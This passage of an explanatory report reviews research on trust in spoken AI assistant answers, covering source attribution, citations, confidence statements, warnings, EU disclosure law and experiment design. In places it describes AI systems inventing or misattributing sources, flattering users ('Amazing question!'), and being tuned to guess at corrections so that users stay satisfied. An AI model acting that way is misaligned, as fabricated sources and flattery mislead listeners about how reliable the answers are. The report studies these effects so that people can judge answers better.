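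Some workers commented that sources mattered for facts but not for matters of opinion. Łajewska and Balog conclude that attribution mainly helps with factual questions, which would include how long rice keeps. The evidence for this limit is thin because it rests on comments rather than a comparison of the two kinds of question. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 60% of the judgements. Łajewska and Balog also write in their introduction that source attribution had the strongest effect on trust, although linking each statement to its source shifted slightly more choices (27 of 100).

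More detailed evidence can also lower trust. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that divides a chatbot's answer into separate claims, matches them to claims and evidence in scientific papers, and flags the chatbot's unsupported claims. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited two AI-written texts about missions to Mars, one with this system and one with ordinary citations that opened the source passage.

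Their trust in the language model averaged 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail (d = 0.44). The researchers also measured reliance by comparing the original text with each person's edited version:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version).

A score of 1 means someone left the AI's text unchanged. The averages were 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, and the difference was not significant. With PaperTrail, people trusted the model less but kept about as much of its text. They also found PaperTrail harder to use, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest people kept relying on the AI's text to avoid a demanding task.

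The experiment didn't measure whether the edited texts were more accurate, so the lower trust may or may not have been better calibrated. An assistant that named a source for every claim would be a much simpler version of the same idea, and it would also add to the listener's work.

### When a source earns belief it doesn't deserve

The main objection to spoken attribution is that a name can make people believe a claim whether or not the source supports it. The largest experiment on this question, reported in Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), supports this objection. Its 4,927 participants, representative of American adults, saw search results on subjects such as inflation, vaccines and gun control. Adding references to an AI-generated answer made people trust it more and made them more willing to share it. Broken, invalid or made-up references had the same effect as accurate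 ones.

References significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but not in answers about the other six subjects, including vaccines. The effect was larger among people without a college degree.

Another experiment suggests that false citations lose their effect on trust when people look at them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot whatever they liked. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the citations were random web addresses taken from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one.

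The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and people had to point at a number to see the address. They did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). When people had checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. People may have checked mainly the answers they already doubted, so seeing the address may not have caused all of the loss of trust.

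Speech has an advantage because everyone who hears a spoken attribution hears the source's name. A listener would probably notice if an assistant credited its advice on rice to a guitar shop. A plausible name is more dangerous, because a listener who hears "the Food Standards Agency" can't tell from the name whether the agency published the claim.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) provides the best evidence against the objection. In its experiment, 308 people answered 12 difficult two-choice questions with a chatbot's help. The sources were real, relevant web pages that people could open. The table shows how often people agreed with the chatbot.

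| Chatbot's answer | No sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Right, without an explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Wrong, without an explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Right, with an explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong, with an explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Without sources or an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. With sources, people agreed with right answers more often than wrong ones. Sources also helped when the chatbot explained its answer, but not as much.

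The sources did not support the wrong answers, and participants could discover this by opening them. They opened a source for about a quarter of the answers, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected the chatbot's answer when it conflicted with a source. Spoken attribution gives listeners only the source's name, so they would have to look up the page to find the same conflict. Attribution may therefore be less help in rejecting wrong answers when it is spoken, but the extra trust that Li and Aral found does not depend on checking the source.

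Naming a source aloud can improve a listener's calibration only if the source is real and supports the claim. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It finds a supporting page for 60 of its answers, and 54 of those are right. It answers the other 40 from training and gets 20 right. If it names a source only for the 60, a listener who learns the pattern can be well calibrated by being 90% confident in the sourced answers and 50% confident in the others.

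If the assistant names a plausible source for all 100 answers, the names no longer help the listener tell right answers from wrong ones. Only 74 answers are right, so someone who is 90% confident in every answer is overconfident by 16 percentage points. The listener would have been better off with no names and a general idea of how often the assistant is right.

Listeners must also be able to judge the source. Gaiser and Utz's participants rated spoken answers lower when the voice named a weak source, so people can use a source's name to judge an answer when they understand what the name refers to. Many British listeners will recognise the Food Standards Agency, but fewer may know what Chowhound is. Saying "According to the food website Chowhound" takes 1.2 seconds longer than "According to Chowhound", but without the description, listeners could mistake Chowhound for an authority on food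 safety.

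## Other ways to help listeners judge and check an answer

An assistant that doesn't name a source in every answer could still give it on request or show it on a screen. It could also speak in a way that makes listeners more careful. According to Utz in *Hearing or Reading*, people miss errors in speech because a humanlike voice encourages them to assume they are hearing the truth, and because they can't reread what they hear. Most remedies that researchers have proposed address one of these causes or restore the missing source, but few have been tested with spoken answers.

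### Asking where an answer came from

An assistant can keep its answers short by giving the source only when someone asks, "Where did you get that?" For the rice answer, it might reply, "The Food Standards Agency's Home food fact checker, updated in July 2025."

When a listener asks where an answer came from, the assistant can truthfully name the source only if it has kept a record of the page it used. A voice model that received only the facts from a background search would have to go back for the source details. If the answer came from training, the assistant has to say that it has no source.

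Interactive verification functions let users check an answer for themselves. According to IWM, Franziska Gaiser identified them as a potential remedy in the dissertation she defended in March 2026. IWM's article mentions no test of them. Gaiser points out that "their effectiveness depends on users actively engaging with these tools". Her findings suggest that many people won't, since users like the convenience of smart speakers and rarely question the answers.

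Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, measured how often people check a written chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and showed them the chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Each page had a button that opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

| Questions for which people opened an ordinary web page | People |
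|---|---|
| None | 63 |
| One to five | 54 |
| All six | 82 |

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Participants did not check wrong answers measurably more often than right ones (p = .922). They had a search button in front of them and knew that the researchers were recording their visits, so they probably checked more than someone cooking dinner would.

A listener can also ask the assistant to repeat itself, but that may not make up for being unable to reread. González and colleagues cite a study of language learning in which some listeners gained less from hearing material again than from rereading it. In their own experiment, 20% to 45% of the people who received evidence and left a useful comment wanted more than one source. The researchers suggest giving a brief explanation first and more on request, but did not test this.

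### Correcting a mistaken question

Someone who misremembers a source may repeat the mistake in a later question. A week after hearing about rice, the person in Leeds might ask, "Why does the Food Standards Agency say rice keeps for four days?" An assistant that takes the question literally may find nothing or invent a reason. A better reply would be, "The agency's limit is one day. The US Department of Agriculture allows three to four days for leftovers."

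*Clarifying False Memories in Voice-based Search* (2019) tested three ways for a voice search system to correct a detail the user had misremembered, and compared them with answering "I don't know". People were more satisfied when the system told them that it had corrected the detail and how. The tone of the correction also affected their satisfaction.

People even preferred a failed correction to no attempt. The study measured satisfaction, not whether people ended up with accurate beliefs, and this result shows why satisfaction and accuracy can differ. A company that tuned its assistant to please users might teach it to guess at corrections. The researchers also assumed that the system could recognise a false memory, which they describe as a separate research problem.

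### Sending the sources to a screen

A phone or a speaker with a display can show a transcript and links while the assistant talks, or save them for later. Listeners can then reread the answer and open its sources.

Most people ignore the links, however. Yazan and colleagues instructed their chatbot always to provide links, but only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people opened came from them. Those who checked preferred to run their own searches. Participants in He and Liu's study, who also used a written chatbot, clicked on fewer than one source on average. Opening a link takes even more effort for listeners, because they have to stop what they are doing and pick up their phone.

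Checking also doesn't guarantee the right answer. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, but people who consulted more AI tools, such as other chatbots and AI search summaries, were more accurate. The researchers picked questions with conflicting or misleading web sources, which made ordinary searches unusually hard. Participants also chose which tools to use, so the result doesn't show that consulting a second AI tool made anyone more accurate.

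Some listeners can't use a screen at all. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues, in their plan for a study of spoken search results, list people whom voice search can serve, including those who are visually impaired, have low literacy, or are driving, cooking or exercising. A driver who asks about rice can check a saved list of sources after the journey, but that is too late for a driver who asks which road is closed.

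A publisher's logo doesn't help blind users unless it has a text label. A text list giving the publisher, title and date works with a screen reader or a braille display, but the screen reader turns it back into speech that the user has to remember. People who read with difficulty may need the assistant to explain what kind of organisation the source is. All these listeners need to be able to ask for the source aloud and get the answer without using a screen.

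### A different voice or a sound for quoted matter

An assistant could use one voice for its own words and another for a publisher's. The change of voice would mark where a quotation begins and ends, and might help people remember which words came from the publisher.

In *Who said it?*, Beck and Weber (2024) tested how well listeners remembered which of two distinct voices had named an object. A man and a woman each named 15 everyday objects. Participants heard the whole set twice, then saw pictures of the objects and chose "male speaker", "female speaker" or "I'm not sure". Native English speakers chose correctly 73% of the time, and German speakers of English 71%.

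These results show that people can connect spoken words with a voice, but not that two voices work better than one, because no participant heard only one. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann's comparison of similar and dissimilar speakers is better evidence for making voices distinct.

For some of Beck and Weber's participants, each speaker named only objects that typically have the same colour, such as green for broccoli or red for tomatoes, though the pictures were in black and white. This helped native speakers remember who had named what, even though only one of them had worked out the pattern. It did not help the German speakers, who were listening in a second language. Giving each of an assistant's voices a consistent role, such as official advice or news, might therefore help listeners remember which voice said what, but it might help second-language listeners less.

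Using a second voice for quotations can separate the assistant's words from its sources', but it can't identify which of hundreds of publishers is being quoted. The Food Standards Agency and Chowhound would sound alike if they shared that voice. If the quotation voice sounds more authoritative than the assistant's own, people may also believe a weak source more because it is quoted.

A short sound could mark a quotation without a second voice. The nearest proposal is for warnings. In *Everything We Hear*, Pathiyan Cherumanal, Gadiraju and Spina (2024) suggest playing a sound to alert podcast listeners to possible misinformation and let them know that a fact check exists. They favour auditory icons, sounds that people associate with everyday objects or events, because earlier research suggests these are easier to learn than abstract tones.

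They propose testing this on two synthetic podcasts of less than a minute each, about altitude sickness and carpenter bees. The warning would be a whispering wind for the first and a distorted swarm of bees for the second, or alarm bells for either. It could play before the false passage, after it, at both ends or during it. Participants would try to identify the false passage and answer questions about the podcast, to check whether the sound made it harder to follow.

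The paper includes no results, and its literature review found no research on using auditory icons to warn of misinformation. One of its open questions is whether people would understand the sounds without training, which seems doubtful for a whispering wind. Listeners already know the spoken word "quote", which takes about 0.4 seconds to say.

Warning sounds also suit podcasts better than assistants. A podcast app doesn't control what the speakers say, so it may need to flag a false claim. An assistant that knows a claim is false can correct it in words. Both methods depend on someone having checked the claim, and listeners might assume that any claim that isn't flagged or corrected is true.

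### A less human voice

A more mechanical voice might reduce social presence and so make listeners less likely to assume that the assistant is being truthful. It may not help much, since Mariadassou and colleagues found that people followed an automated voice as readily as a human one.

Yazan and colleagues tested a related change with text chatbots. Half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it (p = .030).

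The researchers emphasise that warmth made people agree more with wrong answers, but its estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree whether or not an answer is right. It had no significant effect on how many questions they got right. A plainer manner would probably reduce agreement with right answers as well as wrong ones, so it might make people more cautious without improving their judgement.

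A more mechanical voice could also make answers harder to remember, since students in a study by Snoddy and colleagues recalled fewer words from a computer voice than from a human one. A company could perhaps avoid this by keeping the natural voice but dropping the compliments.

### Saying how sure the assistant is

The best evidence for any of these remedies in speech comes from an experiment by González and colleagues, in which the voice began with a phrase such as "I am 37 percent confident that the answer is". Hearing the confidence level raised the share of correct decisions by about 11 percentage points. The researchers had first adjusted the system's confidence scores to match its accuracy more closely. They did not test written answers that gave a confidence level without evidence, so the experiment can't show whether this remedy helps listeners more than readers.

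Even a clear number doesn't always register. The 37% belonged to the wrong answer about Saint Anthony of Padua, which many people accepted anyway.

Ordinary phrases that express uncertainty can also help people judge an answer, at least in writing. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with them less and were more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that they accepted fewer wrong answers, but still accepted some. Yazan and colleagues report that overall accuracy was still lower than among people who had no AI answers.

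However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a paper on how people and AI systems reach a shared understanding, cites a study in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without becoming more accurate. This can happen when the assistant's hedging doesn't match how likely its answers are to be right.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and hedges on 30 of them:

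| | Hedged answers right | Other answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges mostly when wrong | 15 of 30 (50%) | 65 of 70 (93%) |
| Hedges at random | 24 of 30 (80%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |

In the first case, a listener has good reason to check the hedged answers. In the second, the hedges lower trust in 30 answers that are as reliable as the rest.

People also interpret the same words differently. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can indicate whether an answer is factual, notes large differences in what people take "very confident" to mean. A percentage is more precise, but it is only as reliable as the score it is based on.

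With practice, people can learn to correct for inaccurate confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants adapted over repeated trials to an AI system whose stated confidence was too high, too low or reversed (higher confidence meant lower accuracy).

This kind of learning depends on finding out which answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that without such feedback, an adviser that was always wrong was as persuasive as one that was always right. Voice assistants seldom provide that feedback. For example, someone who asks whether three-day-old rice is safe, eats it and feels fine has learned very little about whether the advice was correct.

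An assistant could also convey doubt through its tone. *Look at Me When I Talk to You* (2021), which recorded people's reactions to Alexa's mistakes, observed that Alexa stated wrong answers so definitely that people took longer to realise something had gone wrong. Among González and colleagues' participants who heard only the answer and left a useful comment, about half wanted the voice to vary with the system's certainty.

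Designers know roughly how to make a synthetic voice sound more or less confident. *From Delays to Densities* (2024), a study of ways to communicate uncertain data, summarises research in which speakers seemed more confident when they talked faster and louder, at a lower or falling pitch, with fewer and shorter pauses. These cues have the same effects in synthetic speech. But in most of the studies, listeners judged how confident the speaker sounded, not how reliable the information was.

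A doubtful tone might therefore make the assistant seem nervous without helping anyone catch an error. Because people expect hesitation from a person, it could also make the voice sound more human and strengthen the social presence that a plainer voice is meant to reduce. Until someone tests both, it is safer to express doubt in words than in tone.

### General warnings

A general warning applies to the assistant as a whole rather than to a particular answer. Chatbots often display one on the screen, such as "AI can make mistakes". A voice assistant could say this in 1.6 seconds, but people would probably stop noticing it if it came with every answer.

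*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested longer written warnings on 500 American adults. One group saw only the standard disclaimer. The other four read cards about the risks of language models, either in general or specifically in health. Two of these groups also read why models make errors, for example because a model generates text by probability and has limited ability to trace its sources. Everyone then saw the same five conversations about health.

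Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards (d = −0.45). Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones (d = −0.26). Explaining why models make mistakes had no significant effect on trust (d = −0.21, p = .071). A second test of the same comparison gave p = .046, so the explanation may have a small effect, but there is little sign that it is worth the extra reading.

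The warnings also did not make people more confident about when to rely on a language model. Their confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 with the disclaimer, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues did not ask anyone to distinguish accurate answers from false ones, so it is unclear whether the loss of trust was deserved.

Gaiser and Utz's first experiment shows why that matters. Listeners rated accurate answers 5.85 and false ones 5.49. If a warning lowered every rating by 0.33 points, false answers would fall to 5.16, the rating readers gave them, but accurate answers would also fall, to 5.52. Listeners would be more suspicious of every answer, but discernment would still be 0.36.

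### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to disclose that an assistant or a recording is artificial, but not where a claim came from.

Companies that supply AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Suppliers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Organisations that publish a deepfake, which is artificial content that could pass for a real person, place or event, must disclose that it is artificial. They must also disclose when text published to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

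An assistant could therefore comply while saying "Cooked rice keeps for one day in the fridge" without naming a source. The mark in the audio would let software detect that the voice was synthetic, but it wouldn't identify the Food Standards Agency as the source. The mark might still help someone who finds a false radio segment online, like the one NewsGuard obtained from ChatGPT.

Under the Act as adopted, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. The proposal did not add a duty to attribute claims.

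### How to test a remedy

Researchers could test any of these remedies by extending Gaiser and Utz's design. A new experiment would divide people at random into four groups:

| | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | Group A | Group B |
| Read | Group C | Group D |

Everyone would get the same answers, half of them false, and would believe they came from the same assistant. Groups C and D would read transcripts.

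Participants would rate each answer immediately, and the researchers would calculate each group's discernment. B − A shows whether the remedy helps listeners, and (B − A) − (D − C) shows whether it helps them more than it helps readers. For example, if discernment rose from 0.36 to 0.50 among listeners and from 0.57 to 0.60 among readers, the remedy would have raised listeners' discernment by 0.14, which is 0.11 more than it raised readers' discernment.

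A day later, the same people would see the claims mixed with new ones. For each claim, they would choose a publisher, "the assistant named no source" or "I didn't get this claim". This would show when people credit an unsourced answer to a publisher. A multinomial model could then separate memory from guessing, as in the research on similar speakers. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues also plan a memory test for spoken search results, but theirs asks people to put the passages back in order rather than name their sources.

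The delay creates an ethical problem. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues note that researchers may have to give participants a written summary afterwards so that they don't retain biased information. A summary that corrected the false answers on the first day would spoil the test on the second. The false answers would therefore have to be harmless to believe overnight, which makes advice on medicine or eating old rice a poor choice.

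The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. For a comparison of two groups, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number in each is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

With d = 0.25, this gives 15.68 / 0.0625, or about 250 people per group. That is a reasonable target for discernment as well as credibility, because listeners and readers in Gaiser and Utz's first experiment differed in discernment by a d of about 0.27. This estimate divides the difference of 0.21 points by a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 for individual scores, inferred from the experiment's confidence interval.

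Finding out whether a remedy helps listeners more than readers takes many more people, because the uncertainty in all four groups adds up.

| What the study has to detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A remedy that helps listeners by d = 0.25 | 250 | 500 in two groups |
| A remedy that helps listeners by d = 0.25 more than readers | 500 | 2,000 in four groups |
| A remedy that helps listeners by d = 0.125 more than readers | 2,000 | 8,000 in four groups |

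The last row is the realistic one for a remedy that removes only half of the listeners' disadvantage. Researchers would need to recruit extra people to allow for those who don't return the next day. If most of the variation in discernment scores is noise, giving each person 12 answers instead of six would nearly halve the number of people needed. It would also make the result less likely to depend on one unusually plausible false answer.

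Optional remedies are harder to test because not every listener uses them. Suppose one listener in five asks for the source, and asking improves their discernment by d = 0.5. The average improvement across everyone who could have asked is only 0.1, so detecting it takes about 1,570 people per group. A fair comparison includes everyone who had the option. Comparing only the people who asked with those who didn't could mislead, because Yazan and colleagues found that people who check tend to trust chatbots less in the first place.
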